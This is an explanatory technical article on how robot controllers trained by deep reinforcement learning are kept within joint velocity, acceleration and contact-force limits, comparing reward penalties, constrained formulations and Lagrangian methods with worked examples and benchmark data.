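# Enforcing velocity, acceleration and force limits in robot controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning

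## What it means for a learned controller to respect a limit

Deep reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a neural network to control a machine. During training, the network moves a robot, usually a simulated one. A reward function scores each movement, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. Engineers have used the method to make legged robots walk, to manipulate objects with robotic hands and to race drones.

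A robot must also stay within physical limits. A joint must not turn faster than its mechanism allows, and an arm that works beside people must not hit them hard enough to injure them. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard training algorithms do not guarantee that the finished controller stays within such limits. These algorithms train the controller to raise its score, and a fast, rough movement may score well. An engineer can introduce the value of a limit at several places in the system, and the choice of place determines whether the limit holds whatever the network outputs or only as far as the network has learned to respect it.

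### The control loop

A learned controller runs in a loop. At each decision step, the robot's software assembles an observation, typically joint positions and velocities plus information about the surroundings and the task. The trained network, or policy, maps this observation to an action.

The action is seldom a motor current. In the usual arrangement, which Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, describe, the policy outputs a target position q_d for each joint, and a low-level controller turns the gap between target and measurement into motor torque τ:

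τ = K_p (q_d − q) + K_d (q̇_d − q̇) + g(q)

Here q is the measured joint position and a dot marks a rate of change. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, the second acts like a damper, and the third cancels gravity. This is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, and the constants K_p and K_d are its gains. The walking policy that Mestres and colleagues trained for a Unitree G1 humanoid sets new joint targets 50 times a second for a PD controller to track.

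During training, each step t also yields a reward r_t. The algorithm maximises the return, which is the sum r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead (two seconds at 50 decisions a second) counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

Most of the studies discussed below train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). During training, the policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, usually a bell curve for each joint, and the software draws an action from it, so the robot keeps trying variations. PPO runs a batch of episodes, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average from that situation, and makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that neural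 network policies can collapse after a single bad update. PPO guards against this by clipping its objective, so that once an action's probability has moved a set proportion from its old value, often 20%, moving it further doesn't improve the objective.

Reinforcement learning is designed to raise a policy's average reward. Kiemel (2024), in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this optimisation does not guarantee good behaviour in every state, so a policy can break a limit even after training has finished and its actions are no longer random. Moving from a simulator to a real robot adds to the risk, because no simulator reproduces friction and mass exactly.

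### Four limits on a joint, and where the numbers come from

*Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) gives four conditions that a single joint must satisfy at all times. They bound its position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). Many studies leave out jerk, but unbounded jerk causes vibrations and shortens the life of the joint. The right-hand column below gives the values for the base joint of a widely used research arm, from Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*.

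| Quantity | Condition | Franka Research 3, joint 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max | −2.90 to 2.90 rad |
| Velocity | v_min ≤ v ≤ v_max | −2.62 to 2.62 rad/s |
| Acceleration | a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max | −10 to 10 rad/s² |
| Jerk | j_min ≤ j ≤ j_max | −5,000 to 5,000 rad/s³ |

The manufacturer's limits are outer bounds, but users can set tighter ones to keep an arm inside part of its workspace or make it move more smoothly.

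People nearby impose further limits, which are usually set first as forces. *ISO/TS 15066*, a technical specification for robots that share space with workers, lists a maximum contact force for each region of the body. (The 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 includes requirements from it, according to The Robot Report.) *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) converts these forces to speeds. It treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k, so a permitted force f corresponds to a permitted energy E = f²/(2k), and it assumes that all the kinetic energy of the collision goes into the body part. The highest safe speed is then √(2E/m), where m is the effective colliding mass. For example, a permitted force of 100 N and a stiffness of 50,000 N/m allow 0.1 joules, which limits the speed to 0.2 m/s for an effective mass of 5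 kg and 0.1 m/s for 20 kg.

A single speed limit for all robots protects people unevenly. The final draft of ISO 10218-2 includes a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) object that a heavy robot at that speed can still exceed the permitted contact forces. The safe force also depends on whether the body part can move away. In experiments they cite, a body part free to do so could safely take up to 20 times the force that a clamped one could.

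### Three requirements that share the name "constraint"

Even after a joint's speed limit is set at, say, 1.0 rad/s, the designer must decide how strictly the controller has to obey it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) identifies seven common constraint formulations, and three of them are enough to classify most claims about robot limits.

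In the strictest sense, a limit is a hard limit, which must hold at every step of every run, so that the speed, for example, never exceeds 1.0 rad/s. Kiemel adds that it must also hold between decision steps, because the robot moves continuously while the policy decides only at intervals.

A weaker requirement, called a joint chance constraint, bounds the probability of violation. The chance that the speed exceeds 1.0 rad/s at least once in an episode must be at most δ, say 1%.

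Weaker again, and by far the most common in reinforcement learning, is a bound on expected total cost. Its setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes the control loop by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. A CMDP, in the definition that Achiam and colleagues take from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, adds a cost function C and a cost budget d. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

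E[ C_0 + γ C_1 + γ² C_2 + … ] ≤ d

where C_t is the cost at step t. If C is 1 on every step above the speed limit and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1, the left-hand side is the average number of too-fast steps per episode. With γ below 1, late violations come cheap: at γ = 0.99, one at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start.

These requirements differ greatly in strictness. Suppose a policy breaks the limit with probability 0.00135 at each step, independently of all other steps. This is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lands more than three standard deviations above its mean, a margin many engineers would consider comfortable. At 50 decisions a second, a 20-second episode has 1,000 steps. The probability of completing it without a violation is 0.99865 to the power 1,000, or about 26%, so about 74% of episodes contain at least one violation. The expected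 cost, counted as the number of steps that break the limit, is 1.35 per episode. The policy therefore meets a cost budget of 2 but fails both a 1% chance constraint and a hard limit, which allows no violations. Reducing the share of episodes with a violation to 1% would require a per-step probability of about one in 100,000.

Real violations are rarely independent and tend to cluster, because a joint that is too fast now will probably still be too fast 20 milliseconds later. If 5% of episodes contained a burst of 27 too-fast steps and the rest none, the expected cost would again be 1.35, but far fewer episodes would contain a violation. The average cost alone therefore does not determine the probability of a violation, but it does cap it. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violating steps, so keeping that number to 0.01 guarantees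 that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. Mestres and colleagues use a similar relation. Training directly on whether a violation occurred tended to stall, so they used a cumulative cost constraint strict enough to imply the probability bound, with a small slack when γ is below 1. A policy can still meet the probability bound without meeting the cost constraint, and they call the two formulations "not equivalent".

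A policy can be optimal for an expected-cost constraint and still behave erratically. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a toy problem in which one action brings a unit of reward and a unit of damage, and the other ends the accumulation. If damage may never exceed 5 units, the best policy incurs exactly 5 units of damage in every episode. If only the average damage is limited to 5, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 at each turn, so about one episode in six has no damage and about 13% have more than 10 units.

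Another formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues requires the *expected* cost at each step to stay below a threshold. Although it applies at every step, it is not a hard limit, because individual episodes can exceed the threshold. For example, if the cost is speed and the threshold is 1 rad/s, a joint that moves at 0.5 rad/s in half of all episodes and at 1.3 rad/s in the other half satisfies the constraint, because its average speed is 0.9 rad/s.

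### Limits on the command and limits on the response

A requirement also needs an object. Software has complete control over the command it sends, and much less over what the robot then does.

Limiting a command can take one line of arithmetic. On a six-joint Piper arm, *Prism-GRPO* (2026) caps the change in joint position at 0.05 rad per control tick. If the policy outputs a larger change for any joint, the code scales down the changes for all six by the same factor, which preserves the direction of the movement. This would limit the commanded speed of each joint to 2.5 rad/s at 50 ticks a second, or 1.0 rad/s at 20. The cap on commands holds however badly the policy is trained, because the code applies it to the policy's output before the command reaches a motor.

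The joint's actual acceleration depends on the motor torque, the inertia of everything the joint carries, friction, and whatever the arm is touching. The controller's gains also affect the motion, so Bronars and colleagues had to compute a different series of position targets for each set of gains to produce the same motion.

A limit on velocity does not by itself limit contact force. In the hand controller of *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* (2026), the commanded position keeps moving towards its target after an object has stopped the finger, and the growing gap between the commanded and measured positions produces the grip. Suppose the command advances at a permitted 0.5 rad/s for 0.2 s while the finger stands still. The gap is then 0.1 rad. With a spring gain of 2 N·m/rad, the joint pushes with 0.2 N·m, or 4 N at a fingertip 5 cm away. After another 0.2 s the force has doubled, although both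 the command and the finger have stayed within the velocity limit. A controller can instead react to measured force, but Thumm and colleagues cite evidence that robots which stop on detecting contact do so too slowly to reduce the first peak in force by much.

Most guarantees in this field therefore apply to commands. Kiemel proves that the generated trajectory setpoints satisfy all four joint limits, but assumes that the low-level controller tracks them accurately. Accurate tracking requires a collision-free path and motors that can produce the required torque. The limits in the Franka table also apply to the commanded trajectory, and a command that violates one aborts the motion. Manufacturers leave a margin for the difference between commanded and actual motion. For example, in earlier documentation, Franka Robotics set the velocity limits for commands below those in the datasheet so that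 the arm would not trip its safety limits.

### Why the present speed is not enough to check

Even when only the commands have to stay within limits, checking each value against its own limit at each step can fail. For example, a joint may be moving at 0.98 rad/s and accelerating at 2 rad/s², with limits of 1.0 rad/s on velocity, 10 rad/s² on acceleration (as on the Franka arm) and 20 rad/s³ on jerk. Every quantity is within bounds, but even if the controller immediately reduces the acceleration as fast as the jerk limit allows, the joint will reach 1.08 rad/s.

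The joint will still exceed its speed limit. Its velocity rises until its acceleration reaches zero, and at the jerk limit of 20 rad/s³, acceleration takes 0.1 s to fall from 2 rad/s² to zero. Acceleration averages 1 rad/s² over that time, which adds 0.1 rad/s, so the joint reaches 1.08 rad/s whatever the controller does. It crosses the limit after about 0.01 s, before a policy making 50 decisions a second makes its next one, and stays above it for about 0.18 s even under the hardest braking the jerk limit permits.

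Reducing an acceleration a to zero at a jerk j adds a²/(2j) to the velocity. The headroom here is 0.02 rad/s, so the highest safe acceleration is √(2 × 20 × 0.02), about 0.89 rad/s². This assumes the command can change at any instant. Kiemel and Kröger work out the safe range for a policy that decides only at fixed intervals. They start from the same problem, that an acceleration can cause no violation during the next interval and still make a later one unavoidable.

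The trap matters less when the jerk limit is high. At Franka's limit of 5,000 rad/s³, a joint could bring the same acceleration to zero in 0.4 milliseconds, gaining only 0.0004 rad/s. A user who lowers the jerk limit for smoother motion needs a wider margin on velocity. Position and velocity are linked in a similar way, since a joint needs room to stop before the end of its range. Franka Robotics therefore uses a formula that reduces the speed at which joint 1 may move towards the end of its range, starting about 0.9 rad before the end. At 0.1 rad from the end, the limit has fallen from 2.62 to about 0.44 rad/s.

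### Measuring compliance

Four measures are useful when comparing controllers. The violation rate is the fraction of episodes in which the controller exceeds the limit at least once. Peak exceedance is the largest amount by which it exceeds the limit. Average cost is the mean total cost per episode, often the number of steps above the limit, and is the quantity a CMDP bounds. The fourth measure, task performance, is needed because a robot can satisfy a speed limit by never moving.

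If the braking example were the only incident in an episode, it would count as one violating episode, with a peak exceedance of 8% and about nine steps over the limit at 50 decisions a second. A controller can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In one set of 1,000 simulated trajectories from Kiemel and Kröger, only 1.2% contained a violation, yet the highest speed was 14% over the limit. The average may matter most when the concern is a worn gearbox, and the peak when it is a person's hand.

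A report of zero measured violations should also give the sample size. If 1,000 independent episodes pass without a violation, the true rate per episode could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, and the result applies only to conditions like those tested. A proof that the execution code respects the limit has no sampling error, but it depends on its assumptions.

### Where the value of the limit can go

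The most direct way to impose a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the robot exceeds or approaches it. A CMDP method instead puts the limit into a separate cost and adjusts how strongly training penalizes that cost until it fits its budget. Both methods fix the limit's value in the network during training. To keep it adjustable, a designer can make the limit, or the allowed amount of violation, an input to the policy and train across a range of values. Designers can also tune limits after training, as in *See to Reach, Feel to Grasp*, where the controller's gains and velocity limits can be adjusted on the real hardware while the hand policy stays fixed. Finally, an execution layer, which is fixed code between the policy and the motors, can enforce the limit by turning each request into a permitted command.

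## Limits written into the reward as penalties

With a reward penalty, the training code computes the task reward at each step and subtracts a weight w times a measure of how far the robot has exceeded the limit. PPO needs no modification because the reward is still a single number per step. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue in *Position* against fixed penalties for strict requirements, accept that such penalties are simple to use and often adequate after moderate tuning. However, if breaking the limit earns more task reward than the penalty removes, the highest-scoring policy breaks it.

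### What each penalty makes optimal

Suppose a robot's task reward equals its speed v, its speed limit is 1, and its motor can reach 2. The speed that maximizes its total reward depends on the form of the penalty.

| Penalty | Reward at speed v | Speed with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward on violation | v up to the limit, 0 above it | 1.00 |
| Linear hinge | v − w·max(0, v − 1) | 2.00 if w < 1; 1.00 if w > 1 |
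| Squared hinge | v − w·max(0, v − 1)² | 1 + 1/(2w) |
| Squared hinge starting at 0.9 | v − w·max(0, v − 0.9)² | 0.9 + 1/(2w) |
| Squared speed, no limit value | v − w·v² | 1/(2w) |

The linear hinge penalty is zero up to the speed limit and then grows in proportion to the excess. Above the limit, each extra unit of speed adds 1 to the task reward and w to the penalty. With w = 0.9, the total reward keeps rising above the limit, so the optimal policy runs the motor at its top speed of 2. With w = 1.1, the total falls above the limit, so the best speed is the limit itself, 1. With w = 1, every speed between 1 and 2 gives the same total.

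A squared hinge, by contrast, has zero slope at the limit, so the first small excess adds almost no penalty. Above the limit, the slope of the total reward is 1 − 2w(v − 1), which reaches zero at v = 1 + 1/(2w). A weight of 5 therefore gives a speed of 1.10, a weight of 50 gives 1.01, and no finite weight gives 1.00. This reflects a general result in optimisation. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as quadratic ones, typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, while some penalties with a kink match it at a finite weight, under further conditions.

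Starting the penalty below the limit avoids this problem. A squared hinge that starts at 0.9 gives a speed of exactly 1.00 at w = 5 and a lower speed at any larger weight. A linear hinge that starts at 0.9 gives a speed of 0.90 for any w above 1. Both hinges can therefore make the robot move more slowly than the limit allows.

The penalty in the last row of the table does not include the speed limit. A weight of 0.5 gives a speed of 1.00 only when each unit of speed adds 1 to the task reward. If the designer doubles the task reward to 2v, the best speed doubles too. The hinges also depend on the size of the task reward. With a task reward of 3v, the linear hinge needs a weight above 3, and a squared hinge with w = 5 gives a speed of 1.30. On a real robot, the value of extra speed also changes from moment to moment, so a linear hinge has to outweigh the largest gain that exceeding the limit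 ever brings.

Recent reward functions mix these forms. The humanoid controller in the *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) uses a linear hinge penalty on joint positions with a weight of 10 and a penalty on changes in the action with a weight of 0.1. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) applies a linear hinge to joint speed and adds squared penalties on speed and acceleration that contain no limit value. *Shape Your Body* (2026) penalizes joint speed with a linear hinge that has a weight of 5 and starts at 90% of the maximum speed. This penalty is averaged over the joints, so if one joint on a 12-joint robot is too fast, its excess speed is penalized at only a twelfth of the nominal weight.

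### When a large enough penalty is sufficient

In a single-step problem, a linear hinge with a large enough weight makes it optimal to stay within the limit. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for whole trajectories. It defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which some controller could avoid failure forever. Outside the kernel, failure is inevitable, so a safe controller is one that never leaves it. The joint in the braking example is already outside the kernel before it exceeds any limit.

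Their theorem assumes that the system is deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that a system outside the kernel fails within some maximum time. Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller is safe. Such a controller also earns as much task reward as the best safe controller could, so in theory a larger penalty than necessary does no harm.

The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of staying safe. Suppose that task rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that a violation follows at most n steps after the action that made it inevitable. The unsafe action earns at most 1 + γ + … + γⁿ and then incurs the penalty p, discounted by γⁿ. Staying safe earns at least zero. The safe action is therefore better whenever

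p > (1 + γ + … + γⁿ) / γⁿ

At γ = 0.99 and 50 decisions a second, a penalty of about 12 is enough if the violation comes 0.2 seconds after its cause. The required penalty rises to about 174 for a delay of 2 seconds and about 15,000 for 10 seconds. A smaller penalty is enough for a joint-speed limit because the violation usually follows its cause within a few steps, whereas a legged robot may stagger for a second or more before it falls. The formula assumes that a violation ends the episode. If the robot can continue and collect more reward, the threshold is higher.

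The penalty needed to enforce a limit also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues computed how large the penalty must be to keep a simplified satellite within a range of distances from a planet. When they rewarded only the desired resting state, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because a satellite about to crash or drift away could collect the reward as it passed through. When the reward discouraged high speeds and thrust, the penalty had to be 136. A reward for joint speed creates the same difficulty as the distance reward, because it is highest just as the joint breaks its limit.

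The result applies to hard limits, not to limits that allow a certain amount of risk. In one of the paper's examples, no penalty makes the policy that takes the permitted risk the only optimal one. Constant violation is optimal when the penalty is below 10, perfect safety is optimal when it is above 10, and all policies score the same when it is exactly 10.

For systems with random outcomes, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty that makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The penalty is the spread of the ordinary rewards multiplied by D/C. D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and C, between 0 and 1, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. If the spread of rewards per step is 1, D is 250 steps and C is 0.1, the penalty is 2,500. Computing D and C exactly would require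 knowing how every possible policy ends its episodes.

### Why training can miss that optimum

These theorems describe optimal controllers, but training approximates one. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for neural networks. Their proof treats the values of safe and unsafe states as independent, but a network's parameters affect its outputs for both.

Engineers rarely know a real robot's viability kernel or the longest time to failure, so they find the penalty weight by trial and error. In a typical case, the quadruped study *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) used a large weight because earlier policies had reached joint limits for a single time step. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, cite earlier work with as many as 16 reward terms and 11 distinct weights, and an estimate that changing one setting may take four more training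 runs.

A penalty's weight is hardest to tune when the penalty doesn't contain the limit value. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for a network with half its parameters removed, in which it took seven full training runs to find an acceptable weight. In a classification task with a 70% target, they tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. They also construct a problem in which the constraint has no effect at any weight below 1 and is satisfied far more strictly than necessary at any weight above 1, with no intermediate result available. Their criticism applies to penalties such as squared speed, but they exempt classical penalties on the violation itself, which include the hinge penalties.

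**Noise near the limit.** The best speed under a linear hinge is exactly at the limit, but the policy's actions are random during training. Suppose the speed varies around an average that the policy can choose. Raising the average slightly adds that amount to the task reward on every step, and w times that amount to the penalty on each step above the limit. The two effects balance when the fraction of steps above the limit is 1/w. A weight of 1.5, which is more than enough without noise, therefore leaves two-thirds of steps above the limit, and a weight of 100 leaves 1%. The 1% chance constraint discussed earlier required a violation rate of one step in 100,000, which takes a weight of 100,000.

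Zeroing the reward has a similar problem. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best average speed is about 0.90, and about 2% of steps still exceed the limit.

Some of this noise disappears when training ends. With a linear hinge of weight 10 and the same scatter, the average speed settles at about 0.94, so a robot that uses only the average action after training has a margin of 0.06. Scatter caused by uneven ground, contact or sensor errors remains and continues to cause violations.

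Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove a related result for algorithms that give the policy a bonus for acting randomly, such as soft actor-critic. The optimal policy then gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, however, the policy's most likely action is safe in every state where failure is avoidable. In their grid world, where an agent has to walk past a cliff, a larger bonus moved the most likely path further from the edge, but any fixed penalty eventually lost its effect as the bonus grew. In a simulated hopping robot, large bonuses sometimes produced a policy that stood still.

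**Violations with earlier causes.** The action that causes a violation may come several steps before the penalty. In the braking example, the joint is already braking as hard as possible when the penalty arrives. PPO can attribute the penalty to the earlier action if it estimates well how much reward each state leads to, but it has to learn those estimates too. The policy also needs to observe the joint's acceleration, because position and speed alone don't determine whether the joint can still avoid a violation.

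Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable, because this shortens the delay in the formula above. A speed penalty that starts below the limit roughly follows this advice. A more exact penalty would apply to any combination of speed and acceleration from which the robot can no longer brake in time.

Although larger weights are harmless in theory, very large ones can prevent learning in practice. *CSPO* warns that they make the training signal noisier and policies over-cautious, and Massiani and colleagues warn of numerical instability when neural networks estimate the values. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a grid world with a lava field, where a quarter of moves were replaced by random ones. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones slowed learning.

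Large penalties can make a policy too cautious to do its task. *Trajectory First* (2025) sharply raised the collision penalty for a robot that had to press a button, and a standard training method then produced policies that never touched the button. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), Freitag, Ceder and colleagues penalised large actions in a set of simulated control tasks. At high penalty weights, training in some tasks got stuck on policies that avoided the penalty but neglected the task. For a mobile robot, they left out the collision penalty because in their tests it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policy.

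Standardising scores, a common step in training, can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty weight. *TAP* (2026) analyses GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares a group of attempts and standardises their scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in ten incurs a penalty so large that differences in task performance hardly affect the scores. After standardisation, that attempt scores −3 and the others about +0.33, whether the penalty was 1,000 or 1,000,000. Raising the penalty only shrinks the differences among the other nine scores. The paper studies agents that carry out tasks for users, not robot controllers, but many PPO implementations standardise their estimates across a batch in the same way.

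### Two penalties on a simulated arm

Kiemel and Kröger measured how often penalties kept a simulated seven-joint KUKA iiwa robot arm within its limits. They rewarded the arm for moving all its joints as fast as possible for five seconds. The ideal motion swings each joint back and forth between the ends of its range, so the task constantly pushes the arm towards its position and speed limits.

Policies were trained with PPO under two reward designs. One set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a position or speed limit. The other gradually reduced the reward once a position or speed passed 50% of its maximum. Both designs were tested at 240 and at 20 decisions a second, with 1,000 episodes for each setting. The table gives speeds and positions as fractions of their limits.

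| Decisions per second | Penalty | Average speed | Violation rate | Peak position | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Zero reward on violation | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 240 | Reduced from half the limit | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 20 | Zero reward on violation | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |
| 20 | Reduced from half the limit | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |

Neither design kept the robot within its limits. Zeroing the reward failed in about half of all episodes, with speeds up to 69% over the limit. The early penalty was much safer but slow, and averaged roughly half of the 0.92 or so that an ideal policy could have reached without breaking a limit. The paper's own method, which enforces the limits outside the network, had no violations and averaged 0.91 and 0.88.

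The peak values also show which limit was violated. With the early penalty at 240 decisions a second, no joint exceeded 90% of its speed limit, so the violations in 8.0% of episodes must have involved position limits. At 20 decisions a second, the violations involved speed limits instead.

Zeroing the reward is a weak penalty by the standard of the sufficient-penalty theorem. It removes at most one step's reward for each step in violation, so a violation lasting 20 milliseconds loses the reward for only about 0.4% of a five-second episode. If a violation follows its cause by 0.2 seconds and γ is 0.99, the formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 63 times the largest single-step reward at 240 decisions per second and about 5 times at 20. This difference may be one reason why violations were rarer at the lower rate, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

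The benchmark is therefore good evidence against these two designs on a task that rewards working close to the limits. It did not include other penalty weights or a large negative penalty, so a different reward might give a better result. Sampling error is small, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.1% for the 1.2% rate, but this interval does not account for variation between training runs.

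### What careful reward design can achieve

Where a penalty begins can matter more than its size. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) used PPO to train a simulated Franka arm to reach targets past two pillars. The policy could not observe the pillars, whose average positions stayed the same throughout training. When the reward penalised only collisions, the arm passed within 9.6 mm of the pillars because shorter paths scored higher and extra clearance added no reward. Adding a squared penalty that began 80 mm from the pillars' surfaces increased the minimum clearance to 47.9 mm.

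Hao then tested the policies on wider pillars. With the early penalty, the arm reached its target without a collision in more than 88% of episodes as the radius grew from 30 to 55 mm. Without it, the rate fell below 10% at the largest radius. Raising the ordinary collision penalty by a factor of 25 to 50 produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The early penalty made the path about 19% longer, and the policy could not widen the margin for a wider pillar. The experiment concerns distance, but the speed penalties above involve the same trade-off.

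Ending the training episode at the first violation also acts as a penalty, because the policy loses all later reward. With a task reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted loss can approach 100, whereas setting the reward to zero for a single step loses only 1. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) uses reward penalties to discourage motions unsuited to the hardware, and ends the episode when the robot breaks a critical limit on joint position, wheel speed or motor current. It phases in this termination rule gradually so that the policy can explore early in training.

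*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) makes episode termination probabilistic and states the limits in physical units, including 1.5 rad/s for upper-body joints and 10 rad/s for the lower body. This replaces the usual smoothness penalties. The designer can choose the limits from measured motion instead of searching for penalty weights, but the policy still has to learn to obey them.

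Ending an episode when a limit is violated can encourage violations if rewards are negative. If a policy earns a net −0.5 per step, ending the episode early improves its score. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) identifies a subtler version of this problem in methods that scale down the whole reward in proportion to the probability of ending. If a violation raises that probability to 50%, it halves the penalty for, say, using too much power, and at 100% the penalty vanishes. To prevent this, the paper makes every reward term non-negative and rewards low power use instead of penalising high use, so that a violation can only reduce the return.

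*A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues, 2026) shows how far reward and termination design can shape a quadrotor's speed. The team trained three controllers for a simulated 33-gram Crazyflie drone: a fast "acrobatic" one, a baseline and a slow one for inspection work. All three used PPO with the same settings and six million training steps. The reward combined terms for reaching the target position, staying level, moving slowly and changing the motor commands smoothly. Flying at a speed of 1 instead of hovering reduced the reward by about 0.03 per step for the acrobatic policy, 0.06 for the baseline and 0.12 for inspection. Training episodes also ended when the speed exceeded 1.0, 0.8 or 0.2 respectively.

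The approach produced three distinct behaviours. Over 100 ten-second trials, the acrobatic policy settled fastest and the inspection policy slowest, and all three ended within 2% of the target. At least three-quarters of trials had no overshoot in position. Results varied little across five training runs for each policy. A designer could use this approach to make a drone gentler or quicker, but each behaviour requires a new training run. Because the researchers changed several weights and termination bounds together, the study does not isolate the effect of the speed bound.

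Lagos Suarez and colleagues did not report how often the trained policies exceeded the speed bounds, but the slow one may have exceeded its bound. If that bound of 0.2 is in metres per second, a drone that stayed within it could travel at most 2 m in a ten-second trial. More than a quarter of the random starting points could be expected to lie further than that from the target, yet the researchers report that all trials met the expected settling time. Either the bound is in another unit or the drone flew faster in testing than the policy's training episodes had allowed. The researchers ran all the tests in simulation and leave hardware for future work.

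The best result for a fixed penalty comes from a task with little conflict between the goal and the limit. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained a simulated 60-kg Unitree B1 quadruped to walk forward without tilting more than 0.2 rad. They made the penalty proportional to the robot's tilt from level and chose its weight by grid search. The robot exceeded the limit three times in 25,000 time steps while it was still learning. Walking fast does not require tilting, so the penalty slowed the robot only a little. In Kiemel and Kröger's benchmark, the goal and the limit conflicted more, because the arm's reward was highest at the limit itself.

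Few measurements of this kind have been made on physical robots. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained a real quadruped from scratch, and it learned to walk within an hour without falling, but they used a method that adjusts the weights during training instead of the fixed penalty.

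## Training methods that adjust the pressure to comply

An engineer who sets a fixed penalty weight has to guess how much task reward the policy could gain by breaking the limit. With other training methods, the engineer specifies the limit in physical units and how much violation to allow, and the algorithm finds the weight automatically. During training, it measures how much the current policy violates the limit and raises or lowers the weight accordingly.

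### A multiplier that follows the measured cost

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, call the Lagrangian method the predominant tool in this area. It starts from the CMDP's requirement that the expected cost J_C stay within the budget d, and turns that requirement into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the multiplier:

J_R − λ (J_C − d)

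Here J_R is the expected return. Training changes the policy to increase this quantity and changes λ, which cannot fall below zero, to decrease it. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their cost to estimate J_C.
2. Subtract the budget d.
3. Change the multiplier in proportion to the difference: λ ← max(0, λ + κ (J_C − d)), where κ is a small step size.
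4. Update the policy, for example with PPO, using the reward minus λ times the cost.

Suppose the cost is the number of steps per episode above a speed limit, and the budget is 25. Each step above the limit earns one extra unit of task reward but incurs a penalty of λ, so speeding increases the net reward only when λ is below 1. A single update changes a policy only slightly, so assume each one changes the cost by 50 × (1 − λ). With κ = 0.01, an initial multiplier of 0.80 and an initial cost of 35, training proceeds as follows.

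| Round | Measured cost | Cost minus budget | New multiplier | Change in cost after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0 | +10.0 | 0.90 | +5.0 |
| 2 | 40.0 | +15.0 | 1.05 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 37.5 | +12.5 | 1.18 | −8.8 |
| 4 | 28.8 | +3.8 | 1.21 | −10.6 |
| 5 | 18.1 | −6.9 | 1.14 | −7.2 |
| 6 | 10.9 | −14.1 | 1.00 | −0.2 |
| 7 | 10.8 | −14.2 | 0.86 | +7.0 |
| 8 | 17.7 | −7.3 | 0.79 | +10.6 |
| 9 | 28.3 | +3.3 | 0.82 | +8.9 |

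The multiplier oscillates around one unit of reward per step, a value the engineer never had to supply. If the task reward doubled, the multiplier would oscillate around two.

The cost averages about 25 over the nine rounds but never settles there. The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it rises for as long as the cost is over budget. It peaks in round 4, two rounds after the cost does, and by then it is large enough to push the cost far below the budget. The multiplier then falls for too long, and the cost climbs again. These swings matter because the engineer deploys a single policy, which spends 40 steps over the limit if it is the one measured in round 2 and 11 if it is the one measured in round 7.

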